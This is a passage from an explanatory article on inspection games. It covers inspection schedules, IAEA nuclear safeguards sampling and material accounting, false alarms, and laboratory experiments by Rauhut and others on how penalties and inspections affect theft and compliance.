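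Violations remain because the number of visits is fixed. If the inspector instead visited in each period with probability 1/2, independently of earlier periods, the inspectee would learn nothing from counting past visits and would never gain from a violation. This takes 1.5 visits on average, whereas two guaranteed visits, even with commitment, still leave a violation in one case out of seven. That supports von Stengel's suggestion that a treaty should set a frequency, although the inspector would then need enough staff for years that happen to have many visits.

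### When the game goes on after a catch

Ending the game at the first detected violation is reasonable in arms control, since a state caught breaking a treaty will face much closer surveillance. But a smuggler or a polluter may pay the fine and carry on.

Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm with truckloads of toxic waste. Legal disposal costs a certain amount per load. Dumping a load in the river costs nothing if the inspector is absent and 1 if the inspector is there. The firm can dump one load a day, and at the end the inspector visits its yard and makes it dispose of any remaining loads legally.

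Suppose legal disposal costs 0.5, and the firm has 20 loads and 20 days. The inspector can watch on only one day. His best plan is to watch on the first day with probability 1/2, then on the second with the same probability if he hasn't yet watched, and so on. This contradicts the maxim quoted by Ferguson and Melolidakis that a threat is more powerful than its execution. If the first catch ended the game, von Stengel's formula would give a probability of only 1/21 for watching on the first day.

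The difference is that the firm has a new load to deal with every day, and its choice today doesn't affect its prospects tomorrow. It therefore only compares the 0.5 for legal disposal with the chance of paying 1. Until the inspector has used his visit, each day repeats the single inspection game, with the inspection rate that makes the firm indifferent. In Dresher's game, an inspectee who violates today gives up the chance to do it more safely later.

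One visit still achieves very little here. Even the best schedule costs the firm just under 1 in total, while disposing of all 20 loads legally would cost it 10.

Minoru Sakaguchi had studied a similar game, in which the inspectee can act several times and a catch doesn't end the game. He found that the game's value is proportional to the number of intended violations. Ferguson and Melolidakis proved this for any cost of legal disposal, but they also showed that it depends on an unnatural assumption about a firm with as many loads as days. They replaced that assumption with the rule that the firm pays for legal disposal of every load it doesn't dump. They left open the general formula for a firm with several loads but fewer loads than days.

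In another version, Sakaguchi supposed that the inspectee must commit a given number of violations. The inspector then does best to visit in each period with a probability equal to his remaining visits divided by the remaining periods, which amounts to choosing the dates uniformly at random. With two periods and one visit, he visits in the first period with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. The last period no longer needs extra weight, because the inspectee cannot escape the visit by deciding to comply. A seemingly minor rule change can therefore alter the schedule a good deal. Avenhaus and Krieger compare these models in detail and warn practitioners to check the assumptions behind each one.

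Avenhaus and Krieger also describe a model by Ryusuke Hohzaki in which a smuggler can spread his contraband over several nights. If the chance that a patrol catches him doesn't depend on how much he carries, he should take everything at once or not go at all, because each extra trip adds to the risk of being caught.

### Many inspectees who compare notes

Guzman, Riffo and colleagues (2022), in *A Sequential Stackelberg Game for Dynamic Inspection Problems*, study a related problem in which an inspector can visit only a few members of a group, one after another and never the same one twice. The members tell one another about each visit but don't otherwise cooperate.

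Suppose the inspector picks three of ten shops at random, so each shop starts with a 30% chance of a visit. After the first visit, the chance for each of the other nine falls to 22%. After the second, it is 12.5% for the remaining eight, and after the third it is zero. A shop faces no further risk of inspection once it has been visited. News of the visits therefore helps the whole group, just as counting visits helps the single inspectee in Dresher's game.

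### Detecting a violation in time

In Dresher's game, a violation leaves no trace once its period is over. This assumption fits a smuggler who crosses a strait at night, but plutonium that a state removed in March is still missing in June. In that case, the important thing is how soon the inspector finds out.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to verify that states do not divert material to weapons. Its safeguards aim at timely detection, and at deterrence through the risk of early detection. Avenhaus and Krieger connect "early" with models in which every day of delay is a loss, and "timely" with models in which detection is too late after a deadline.

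According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's deadline for detecting a diversion is about the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger report that this ranges from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. The deadline assumes that the state has already built the plants it needs, tested the processes and made the other parts of the bomb. The agency may accept longer times in states where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

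Avenhaus and the physicist Morton Canty modelled early detection in *Playing for time* (2005). A thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any diversion, and the inspector can make a few shorter visits before then. The state gains more the longer a diversion goes undetected, but it also incurs a fixed penalty. Their full model allows for inspector errors, but the logic is easiest to follow if we assume that every visit finds any diversion already under way.

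A state that watches the inspectors does best to start a diversion at the beginning of the year or just after a visit, since it then has the whole gap until the next one. The inspector therefore spaces the visits evenly to make the longest gap as short as possible. One visit in the middle of the year limits a diversion to six months, and two evenly spaced visits limit it to four. He can even publish the dates, because a diversion started between visits is still detectable when he arrives. In Dresher's game, publishing the dates would defeat the inspections, because the inspectee could violate on the other dates without being caught.

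Secrecy becomes useful again if the inspector can check without the state noticing. Avenhaus and Krieger trace this case to a 1982 paper by H. Diamond. If there is one hidden check, the inspector picks a random date from roughly the first 63% of the year, with later dates somewhat more likely. The expected time to detection is then at most 37% of a year, about 19 weeks, compared with 26 weeks if the state can see the visit.

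Secrecy also matters when there are more facilities than visits. Suppose a state has two facilities and the inspector can make one visit. He should go a third of the way through the year, to a facility chosen at random. He can announce the date but not the facility. A diversion that starts on the first day lasts four months if he picks the right facility and twelve if he doesn't, or eight on average. One that starts just after his visit also lasts eight months.

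Whether the visits deter the state depends on the penalty. Suppose the penalty would cancel out the gain from five months of undetected diversion. With one visit, a diversion lasts six months and is worth the risk. With two, it lasts four months, and the state complies. Avenhaus notes that if the penalty outweighs a full year's gain, the inspection at the end of the year is enough by itself. In *Playing for time*, the state either complies for certain or violates for certain, whereas Dresher's inspectee violates with some probability as long as visits are scarce. Nobody knows the state's gain and penalty well enough to say how many visits deterrence takes, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The agency can still calculate how much sooner an additional visit would reveal a diversion.

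*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) covers the other case, in which the inspector has to detect a violation within a critical time. If we divide the year into periods of that length, and a visit reveals only a diversion from its own period, the result is Dresher's game again. For low-enriched uranium the whole year is one period, so an annual inspection is timely. For plutonium metal there are 52 periods. With 12 visits, equal gains and losses, and a state that keeps count of the visits, the inspector visits in the first week with probability 22%. A diversion that week would have a 78% chance of escaping timely detection, even though visits average one a month.

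## What if an inspection can miss a violation or accuse the innocent?

In Dresher's game, an inspector who visits in the right period always finds the violation, and he never accuses an honest party. Real inspections can go wrong in both ways. A customs officer may search a smuggler's car and overlook the hidden compartment, and a badly adjusted speed camera may record a driver who kept to the limit as speeding. The second kind of mistake, reporting a violation where there was none, is called a *false alarm*.

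Suppose an inspection catches a violator with probability d and raises a false alarm against someone who complied with probability α, and anyone accused pays the penalty p. If the inspector checks at rate y, a violator expects g − y × d × p, while someone who complies expects −y × α × p. Complying is at least as good when

y × (d − α) × p ≥ g.

In the theft game with a penalty of 25, an inspector who makes no mistakes deters theft by checking 20% of cases. If he catches only 80% of the thieves he checks, he needs a rate of 5/(0.8 × 25), or 25%. If he also accuses 5% of the honest people he checks, the rate rises to 5/(0.75 × 25), or about 27%. False alarms weaken deterrence because honest people also risk the penalty. A test that accuses honest people as often as thieves deters nobody, however heavy the penalty.

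With a penalty of 6, no inspection rate is high enough to deter theft. Even if the inspector checked everybody, a thief would gain 5 and lose only 4.8 on average.

At the inspection rate that just deters theft, an honest person loses α × g/(d − α) on average, or 0.33 here, whatever the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 25, one honest person in 75 pays it. With a penalty of 250, the inspector can check a tenth as often, so only one in 750 pays, but each pays ten times as much. Becker's cheapest policy of rare checks and very large fines therefore doesn't increase the average loss to innocent people, but it concentrates that loss on a few of them.

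Missed violations also affect an inspector who hasn't committed to an inspection rate. A check now earns him 10 only if the person is a thief and he notices, so theft has to rise from 50% to 62.5% before checking is worthwhile. If each false alarm also lowers his payoff by 10 because of complaints and paperwork, theft has to reach about 65%.

### How many items to check, and how closely

In their 2002 survey, Avenhaus and colleagues treat an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspector uses data to decide whether the inspectee complied. Because the inspectee can tamper with the data, the test is also a game. They solve one such game in which the inspector verifies a sample of the data the inspectee reported, and another in which he checks whether a plant's stocks and deliveries add up.

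To see how sampling works, suppose a state declares 100 containers of nuclear material but has emptied 10 of them, and the inspector opens 20 at random. The chance that a given empty container is not among his 20 is 80/100. If he has missed that one, the chance that he also misses the next is 79/99, and so on down to 71/91. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.095, so he finds at least one empty container with a probability of about 0.90. In general, with N items, F of them falsified and n checked, the detection probability is

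1 − C(N − F, n)/C(N, n).

If the state had emptied only one container, the probability of detection would be 20%. With two it would be 36%, and with five 68%. The state would therefore like to falsify as few items as possible, but it needs a certain amount of material. The IAEA calls this amount a *significant quantity*, sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, and uses it to work out how many items to check. Geist (2017), in the Los Alamos training course *IAEA Sampling Plan*, considers a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons. The significant quantity for this fuel is 75 kg, so a state would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies. The agency wants a 50% chance of detection here, and checking five randomly chosen assemblies is enough. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, it wants a 90% chance.

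The agency's formula for the number of checks is an approximation, and Krieger and Burr examined its accuracy in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. For the 100 containers with 10 emptied, the formula calls for 21 checks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one emptied container, although 20 are enough.

A state can also take a little from many containers instead of everything from a few. The inspector is then more likely to pick a falsified container, but each is harder to recognise as false. The table gives the chance of detection when the state takes ten containers' worth of material in three ways. The inspector can use a simple detector that shows only whether any material is present, an instrument with a typical error of 10% of the declared amount, or a laboratory analysis with an error of 1%. To avoid false alarms, he ignores any shortfall smaller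 than three times the typical error.

| What the state takes | 20 checks with the simple detector | 20 checks with the instrument | One laboratory analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 10 containers | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Half of the contents of 20 containers | 0% | 99% | 20% |
| A tenth of the contents of all 100 | 0% | 37% | 100% |

If the state knows that the inspector has only the simple detector, it will leave something in every container, and if he has only the instrument, it will take a tenth from each. A single laboratory analysis can detect such small removals, because the state has to make them in nearly every container. Inspectors can therefore combine many crude checks with a few precise ones. In Geist's example of a plant with 200 items, the agency's software recommends six crude checks, three of medium precision and one laboratory analysis for a 50% chance of detection.

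### Balancing the books

When a plant turns plutonium into powder or solutions, there may be no containers to count. The inspector then relies on *material accounting*, which *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) analyses as a game. The inspector takes the measured stock at the start of the year, adds what came in, and subtracts what went out and the stock at the end of the year. The remainder, called *material unaccounted for*, would be zero if no material had disappeared and all the measurements were exact.

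Measurement errors make the remainder positive in some years and negative in others, so the inspector needs a threshold above which he raises an alarm. Suppose the errors in the year's balance follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4 kg, and a state that diverts material takes 8 kg.

| Alarm if the measured loss exceeds | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting the 8 kg |
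|---|---|---|
| 12.4 kg | 0.1% | 14% |
| 9.3 kg | 1% | 37% |
| 6.6 kg | 5% | 64% |
| 3.4 kg | 20% | 88% |

The inspector can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, unless he measures more precisely. If the standard deviation were 2 kg, he would have a 95% chance of detecting a violation at a false-alarm rate of 1%, instead of 37%.

A more sophisticated rule for reading the same balance would not help the inspector. According to the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a basic result in statistics, the best test for a given false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the data are sufficiently more likely under the violation than under compliance. A larger measured loss points more strongly to a diversion, so the best test here raises an alarm when the loss exceeds a threshold. The inspector only has to decide what false-alarm rate to accept.

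The lemma assumes that the tester knows what the violation would look like, but a state can spread a diversion over the year as it likes. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore split the game in two. In the first part, the false-alarm rate is fixed, the inspector chooses the test that maximises the chance of detection, and the state chooses the pattern of diversion that minimises it. If only the total diverted matters, and not the time of detection, the inspector does best to add up the balances for the whole year and ignore any stocktaking in between.

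Suppose the plant also takes stock in July, and each half-year's balance has a standard deviation of about 3.5 kg. The yearly balance still has a standard deviation of 4 kg, because an error in July's stock raises one half-year's balance and lowers the other by the same amount. If the state takes 4 kg in each half, an inspector who tests the halves separately, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for each, detects the diversion at most 42% of the time. If he tests the total with a false-alarm rate of 5%, he detects it 64% of the time. The state can't lower that chance by dividing the 8 kg differently, because the total stays the same. Against an even split, the July figure adds no further evidence, so the inspector can't do better than testing the total.

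### Why the false-alarm rate is a strategic choice

An inspector must also decide what rate of false alarms to accept. The right rate depends on what the state stands to gain and lose, whereas a scientist might pick 5% or 1% by convention.

Suppose the state gains 1 from an undetected diversion, loses b if the inspector detects it, and loses 0.2 from the disruption of a false alarm. As in the error-free game, each side is indifferent between its options in the only sensible equilibrium. The state is indifferent between diverting and complying when the chance of detection is (1 + 0.2α)/(1 + b), where α is the chance of a false alarm. With the standard deviation of 4 kg, this condition determines the threshold.

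| Penalty b | Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.3 kg | 14% | 82% |
| 1 | 8.0 kg | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 11.4 kg | 0.2% | 20% |

A heavier penalty lets the inspector tolerate larger measured losses before raising an alarm, so he disturbs honest plants less often. Good measurements matter at least as much. If his data were uninformative, he would have to raise alarms at random in about 56% of years to keep a state facing a penalty of 1 indifferent between complying and violating, compared with 2.3% in this example.

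The diversion rate again depends on the inspector's payoffs. Suppose he loses 1 if he misses a diversion, 0.5 if he detects one, and 0.1 if he raises a false alarm. With a penalty of 1, the state diverts in about 2.7% of years. If he loses 0.3 from a false alarm instead, because the agency is more afraid of embarrassment, diversions rise to about 7.6%. The threshold stays at 8 kg, but an inspector who loses more from a false alarm will raise an alarm at that level only if diversions are more common.

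Here too, an inspector does better if he can commit to a threshold in advance. Avenhaus and Zamir point out that if he announces one slightly stricter than the equilibrium threshold, the state strictly prefers to comply. He will still raise alarms in a little over 2% of years, all of them false because the state never diverts anything. Avenhaus recounts that arms-control officials often object to models in which a state that has ratified a treaty might cheat. He replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

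### What happens after an alarm

If violations are rare, most alarms are false even when the test is good. Suppose one balance in 1,000 involves a diversion of 8 kg, and the inspector uses the 9.3 kg threshold. In 100,000 balances, he raises about 37 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than 4% of his alarms are correct.

Such an alarm would not justify sanctions, and the IAEA does not impose them on that basis. According to its safeguards glossary, the IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at a small value, such as 1%, to limit the number of cases it has to investigate. It classifies a significant difference in a plant's balance as a "possible anomaly" and looks for an innocent explanation. It may conclude that material is missing only if it finds none. The inquiry makes a false alarm much less harmful to the state than a real detection, so the example above sets the state's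 loss from a false alarm at only 0.2. The inquiry also takes up the agency's staff time and reduces the state's goodwill.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, asked whether false alarms matter for planning visits during the year. Their model has two visits, and the state again gains more the longer a diversion lasts. Without errors, the penalty must outweigh four months' gain to deter the state. If each visit misses a diversion half the time, the penalty must outweigh six months' gain. A false-alarm rate of 1% adds only about two days to that, even if each false alarm does the state as much harm as losing six months' gain. They conclude that planners can ignore false alarms. That is reasonable when false alarms are rare and the agency clears them up quickly, but not if a wrongly accused party receives the full penalty, as in the theft game.

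### When the error rates are unknown

All these calculations treat the error rates as known. In nuclear safeguards, inspectors have to estimate how large the measurement errors are from earlier inspections. If an inspector believes the standard deviation is 4 kg and it is really 5 kg, his 9.3 kg threshold produces false alarms in 3% of years instead of 1%. Burr et al. (2016) used simulations to study how the quality of the conclusions depends on the amount of earlier data.

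Sampling plans also assume that all the items in a group contain the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* studies what happens when the amounts vary. A state that wants to falsify as few containers as possible will choose the fullest ones. If it can get what it needs from eight containers instead of ten, the inspector who opens 20 has an 84% chance of detection instead of 90%.

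A state can also make the errors larger. If measurements at its plant are so imprecise that the standard deviation of the balance is 8 kg, a diversion of 8 kg has only a 9% chance of causing an alarm at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator who plans to cheat therefore has a reason to measure carelessly, and inspectors would find it hard to tell him from an honest operator who is careless. The IAEA therefore checks the operator's instruments and compares their accuracy with international target values.

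Finally, a violator can watch the test and react to it. Avenhaus and Zamir analyse a version of their game in which the state takes some material in the first half of the year, sees the balance, and then decides whether to take the rest. It stops if the measured loss is too high, but the more it has already taken, the higher the measured loss at which it will still continue. They solved this version numerically because it was too complicated to solve with formulas.

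Their model still assumes that the state cannot tamper with the balance. A state with two similar plants might do so by moving material from one to the other between visits, so that the inspectors count it twice. Better instruments would not reveal this, since every measurement would be correct. To counter it, the agency inspects both plants at or near the same time.

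## How do people play inspection games in the laboratory?

Outside the laboratory, the true violation rate is usually unknown because auditors don't know how many violations they missed. In an experiment, the computer records every theft and inspection, and the researcher can change the penalty while keeping everything else the same. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, used such an experiment to test Tsebelis's claim that a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not crime.

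### Stealing under a light and a heavy penalty

The 196 participants, students at the University of Leipzig, first earned money in a knowledge quiz, so that thieves would be taking someone else's earnings. Half then became inspectees and half inspectors for all 30 rounds. Each round, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, and each inspector could pay to check on one inspectee. The payoffs were those of the theft game, with a penalty of 6 in 15 rounds and 25 in the other 15. About half of the participants started with the light penalty and the rest with the heavy one.

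The table shows the equilibrium rates alongside the results Rauhut and Junker report for the same sessions. Each range covers the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | Observed, light penalty first | Observed, heavy penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, penalty 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

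The heavier penalty reduced both theft and inspections. In Rauhut's 2006 slides on the experiment, the estimated drop is 21 percentage points for theft and 15 for inspections, where the theory predicts drops of 0 and 63. As Tsebelis argued, inspectors inspected less when the penalty rose, but the reduction was far too small to cancel the penalty's effect on theft.

The thieves responded sensibly to how the inspectors behaved. With a penalty of 25 and an inspection rate of 40%, a thief loses 5 per theft on average. With a penalty of 6 and a rate of 55%, a thief gains 1.7. People stole less in the first case, although someone who cared only about money would never have stolen in the first case and would always have stolen in the second.

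The inspectors had much less reason to think hard, because each point was worth only 2 cents to them but 10 cents to an inspectee. A pointless check cost an inspector 10 cents, while a successful theft earned an inspectee 50 cents. Rauhut also found that people learned only slowly in this game. Imitation of the kind that Ishikawa and Fontanari model is a less likely explanation, because participants found out whether the other inspectee had stolen but not whether the theft had been profitable.

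In 2015 Rauhut varied the inspectors' reward instead, with 200 new participants. When inspectors earned more for catching a thief, theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspectors also checked more, which it does not predict. Rauhut distinguishes a "strategic" effect, in which a person's incentives change the opponent's behaviour, from an "own" effect, in which they change that person's behaviour. The mixed equilibrium contains only the strategic effect, but both appeared in the experiments.

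### Noisy choices and regret

Game theorists have two leading explanations for the own effect. One is *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. It is the idea that Goeree and Holt applied to volunteers, that people usually but not always choose what pays them best. Mistakes become rarer as they become more expensive. In the usual version, the odds of choosing one action over another are

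e^(λ × D),

where D is the difference in expected payoff and λ measures how precisely people choose. If λ is 0, they toss a coin. As λ grows, the result approaches an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

A noisy thief who was exactly indifferent would steal half the time. If he steals less often than that, stealing must leave him worse off on average than not stealing, so the inspection rate must be above g/p. If the penalty rises, he steals less. Inspectors respond by checking less, which makes stealing a little more attractive again, but because they are noisy too, they never cut back enough to restore the old theft rate.

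The other explanation, *impulse balance*, is due to Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, who set it out in its current form in 2008. Here a player looks back after each round and asks whether the other action would have paid more. If so, he feels an impulse towards it, in proportion to what he missed. Falling below the payoff that he could have guaranteed himself counts double. In the theft game that guaranteed payoff is 0, since a player can always refrain from stealing or checking. The rates settle where each player's impulses in the two directions cancel out:

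- for the inspectee, x × y × 2(p − g) = (1 − x) × (1 − y) × g
- for the inspector, y × (1 − x) × 2k = (1 − y) × x × (r − k)

The left side of the inspectee's condition measures the regret of thieves who were caught, and the right side measures the regret of honest people who were not inspected. A heavier penalty increases only the regret of caught thieves, so theft must fall to keep the two sides equal.

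The next table applies both ideas to the theft game. For noisy choices, λ = 0.2, so each extra point of expected payoff raises the odds of choosing an action by 22%.

| | Mixed equilibrium | Noisy choices | Impulse balance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, penalty 6 | 50% | 59% | 69% | 54–72% |
| Theft, penalty 25 | 50% | 28% | 33% | 33–52% |
| Inspection, penalty 6 | 83% | 54% | 53% | 48–64% |
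| Inspection, penalty 25 | 20% | 39% | 20% | 31–56% |

Both correctly predict the direction of both changes, which the mixed equilibrium does not. Impulse balance has no adjustable parameter, but it predicts too few inspections at the heavy penalty. Neither accounts for how many people went on stealing when they could expect to lose by it. Both also predict the result of the 2015 experiment. If the reward for a catch rises from 10 to 20 at a penalty of 25, impulse balance predicts that theft falls from 33% to 22% and inspections rise from 20% to 30%.

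Rauhut and Junker's third approach was a computer simulation in which artificial players estimate the other side's behaviour from their own past rounds. When these players always chose what paid best given their estimates, their average rates matched the mixed equilibrium. Simulated behaviour came close to the students' when a random number counted for about half of each decision. Adding noise only to the estimates did not reproduce the data at any noise level.

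From this they conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. I think "noise" is too broad a term to support that. Some participants stole much more than others throughout the experiment, so part of the apparent randomness is a stable difference between people. In Harsanyi's model, such differences are enough for a heavier penalty to reduce theft somewhat, even if nobody makes mistakes.

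### Fines and bonuses

The own effect matters most when a policy changes the payoffs of both sides. *Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo and colleagues, 2014) studied two such policies in single encounters between an employer and a worker. Either a worker caught shirking automatically paid the employer a fine, or a worker found working automatically received a bonus from the employer.

In the employer–worker game, a fine of 20 should cut the shirking rate from 0.4 to 0.2, while a bonus of 20 should raise it to 0.7. In the experiment, fines did deter shirking, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. The researchers point out that recent behavioural theories predict this weaker effect. The same two calculations as before, again with λ = 0.2, show why.

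| Shirking rate | Mixed equilibrium | Noisy choices | Impulse balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine or bonus | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Fine of 20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Bonus of 20 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

A fine reduces shirking by making it less attractive to the worker and by making inspection more attractive to the employer. A bonus gives the worker more reason to work but the employer less reason to inspect, so shirking changes little. A firm that introduced bonuses of this kind would probably not see the surge in shirking that the mixed equilibrium predicts, but it would pay for the bonuses and get hardly any extra work.

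### When the same pair keeps meeting

Most employers deal with the same workers every day and can often decide whether to punish or reward them. Nosenzo and colleagues studied this situation in 2016 with 178 people at the University of Nottingham. Each employer played with the same worker for at least 70 rounds, after which every round had a one in five chance of being the last.

In four versions of the game, the employer could spend up to 5 points after seeing how the round had gone. Each point took 3 from the worker in the versions with sanctions and gave the worker 3 in the versions with rewards. In two of the four versions, the employer could do this only if he had inspected.

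| | Inspection rate | Shirking rate | Employer's earnings | Worker's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the single game | 75% | 75% | 15 | 20 |
| No sanctions or rewards | 70% | 46% | 22.8 | 20.1 |
| Sanctions after inspection only | 56% | 29% | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Rewards after inspection only | 76% | 29% | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Sanctions in any round | 55% | 29% | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Rewards in any round | 32% | 15% | 33.0 | 29.5 |

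Even in the plain game, workers shirked much less than predicted. Repeated play makes this possible, because a pair can cooperate, with the employer rarely inspecting and the worker rarely shirking. But employers still inspected in 70% of rounds, so few pairs can have cooperated in this way.

Sanctions seem to have deterred shirking more through the threat of punishment than through the experience of it. After an inspection and the harshest possible sanction, about half of the shirkers shirked again in the next round, roughly the same share as among those the employer let off. Rewards had an effect only when employers paid them. When employers had not inspected, only 2% of workers who received the largest reward for working shirked in the next round, compared with 32% of those who worked and received nothing. But employers did not assign sanctions and rewards at random, and they may well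 be more generous to a worker who has been reliable for 40 rounds. The comparison between the versions of the game is stronger evidence because the researchers decided who could use which instrument.

Some employers could use both sanctions and rewards. They mostly chose rewards, and shirking was about the same as with rewards alone, at 31% if employers had to inspect first and 11% if they did not.

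The 2016 result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2014 finding on bonuses, because the rewards were different. In 2014, the bonus was an automatic transfer that cost the employer as much as the worker received. In 2016, the employer could withhold the reward, and each point he spent was worth three to the worker. He could also tell from his own earnings whether the worker had worked, even without an inspection. That is plausible in a small shop, but a tax office can't reward honest returns without checking them, so the 15% shirking rate is not a fair guide to what rewards could do there.

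### What potential offenders expect

In the mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty fails to deter only if people expect it to make inspections rarer. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) asked people what they expected. Their 675 participants played once, in groups of three. Each group started with a donation of 1,500 points for the German Red Cross, worth nearly 9 euros, and one member could take it. If the taker was caught, the money went to the charity and the taker paid a sanction of 100 to 1,900 points.

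Another member, the monitor, chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%. In one version, the third member chose the sanction and the monitor saw it before acting. In another, the monitor chose both the sanction and the probability, and in another, a computer drew the sanction at random. The potential taker always knew the sanction but not the detection probability, and could earn 2,000 points by guessing that probability correctly.

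Monitors set higher detection probabilities for higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it. Potential takers, however, thought on average that detection was about equally likely whatever the sanction. Of these participants, 34% expected more monitoring with higher sanctions, 33% expected less, and the rest expected no difference or showed no clear pattern.

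These beliefs support Becker's prediction, because a person who expects the same chance of detection at every penalty will be deterred by a heavier one. Taking did fall as the sanction rose. The average participant committed what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and the penalty worked because of it. Everyone played only once, so nobody could find out that the belief was wrong, whereas Rauhut's thieves had 15 rounds at each penalty to notice how often inspectors came.

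The monitors' behaviour is harder to reconcile with that of Rauhut's inspectors, who checked *less* when the penalty was heavier. The likely reason is that the Leipzig inspectors earned a reward for each catch, so they had less reason to check when there were fewer thieves. The monitors earned nothing from detection, and one who cared only about money would always have chosen 25%. Those who paid for more had other reasons. Perhaps they took a high sanction set by a colleague as a sign that the group took theft seriously. Where the monitor set both the sanction and the level of monitoring, strict people may simply have chosen more of each. The evidence on the highest sanction is also thin, because only four groups ended up with it in the two versions where sanctions were chosen.

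### Penalties with a fixed chance of detection

In many experiments, a computer replaces the inspector and detects violations at a set rate, which tests Becker's theory under its own assumptions. Hörisch and Strassmair (2008), in *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, gave one student 90 points and another 50, and let the poorer one take as much as he liked from the richer. With a known probability, the attempt failed and he paid a fixed fine. Because no inspector could respond to the taker's choices, any failure of deterrence would have to come from the taker.

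| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected payoff from taking all 90 | Average amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 140 | 65 |
| 60% | 20 | 74 | 82 |
| 70% | 40 | 49 | 63 |
| 80% | 40 | 36 | 24 |

A student who took nothing kept 50. Moderate deterrence increased theft, and only the strictest setting clearly reduced it. Just under half of the students took everything when there was no penalty, compared with more than 80% when they faced a 60% chance of detection and a fine of 20.

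One possible explanation is that students wanted to share fairly on average. A student who wants equal payoffs takes 20 points when there is no risk, but has to take 65 to equalise expected payoffs when there is a 60% chance of failure and a fine of 20. Hörisch and Strassmair prefer another explanation, that a penalty turns a moral question into a calculation. In support of this, students who had first played with a penalty took 81 points on average when it was removed, compared with 65 among those who had never faced one, though the difference is only marginally significant. The moderate penalties were also too weak to make stealing unprofitable, so the result is a reason for caution about small fines and doesn't contradict Rauhut's finding for large ones.

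Tax experiments of this kind show more conventional effects. Fedeli, Bloise and Costarelli (2026), in *Tax policy levers and taxpayer decision-making*, had participants declare income over 45 rounds, and higher penalty rates made full honesty more likely. Their theoretical model has tax agencies that respond to taxpayers, but the experiment covered only the taxpayers' side, so it does not show whether penalties would still work once auditors adjusted. Participants also became less honest in the round after an audit. Researchers call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters, believing that no shell would land in the same place twice.

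Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025), in *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, brought back human inspectors and let them choose between a thorough inspection and a cheap one that missed many violations. Their 164 participants in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan played firms and regulators. Regulators chose the cheap inspection in over 60% of rounds, yet firms complied far more than the theory predicts for people who care only about average earnings. The best predictor of compliance in one round was compliance in the round before. A thorough inspection increased compliance, but the effect disappeared after about three rounds, and a single fine had no measurable immediate effect.

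Such habits would also weaken people's reactions to changes in policy. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved participants between a frequently inspected group and a rarely inspected one, depending on their compliance record. Compliance changed with the inspection probability and the fine, but less sharply than the model predicted.

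### Students playing for small stakes

The heavy penalty in the Leipzig experiment was 2.50 euros, with no criminal record or lost job. The estimated 21-percentage-point reduction in theft is therefore useless for predicting how a longer prison sentence would affect burglary. The participants in these experiments are also not the people the law most needs to deter, although about a third of those in Friehe and colleagues' study were not students.

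Laboratory results are better evidence about how people reason. Participants knew the payoffs exactly, had no gossip or newspaper reports to confuse them, and in the repeated experiments saw the result of each decision within minutes. If the strategic effect does not fully cancel the own effect here, there is little reason to expect it to do so among drivers who know only vaguely what the fine is and how often the police are out.

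Experience might change that. In 2001 the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found that top tennis players won about equally often whether they served to the left or the right, as a mixed equilibrium requires. Those players had practised one game for most of their lives and played for high stakes. Smugglers and customs officers may also face high stakes, but the officer never learns whether the cars he waved through carried contraband.

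Neutral wording in the instructions does not seem to explain why moderate deterrence backfired. Hörisch and Strassmair avoided words such as "stealing" in their main sessions, which could have made taking feel like a harmless move in a game. They then ran extra sessions that used "stealing" and "penalty", and found the same effect.

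## Does more inspection raise compliance outside the laboratory?

Becker and Tsebelis agree that someone who expects more inspections has less reason to break a rule. They disagree about how inspectors respond when violations become rarer. That response makes field data hard to interpret, because the inspection and violation rates a researcher observes have already adjusted to each other. Suppose three towns play the theft game with a penalty of 25 and a reward of 10 for each catch. Thieves gain more in the second town, and inspections are cheaper in the third.

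| | Gain from theft | Cost of a check | Theft rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 5 | 5 | 50% | 20% |
| Second town | 10 | 5 | 50% | 40% |
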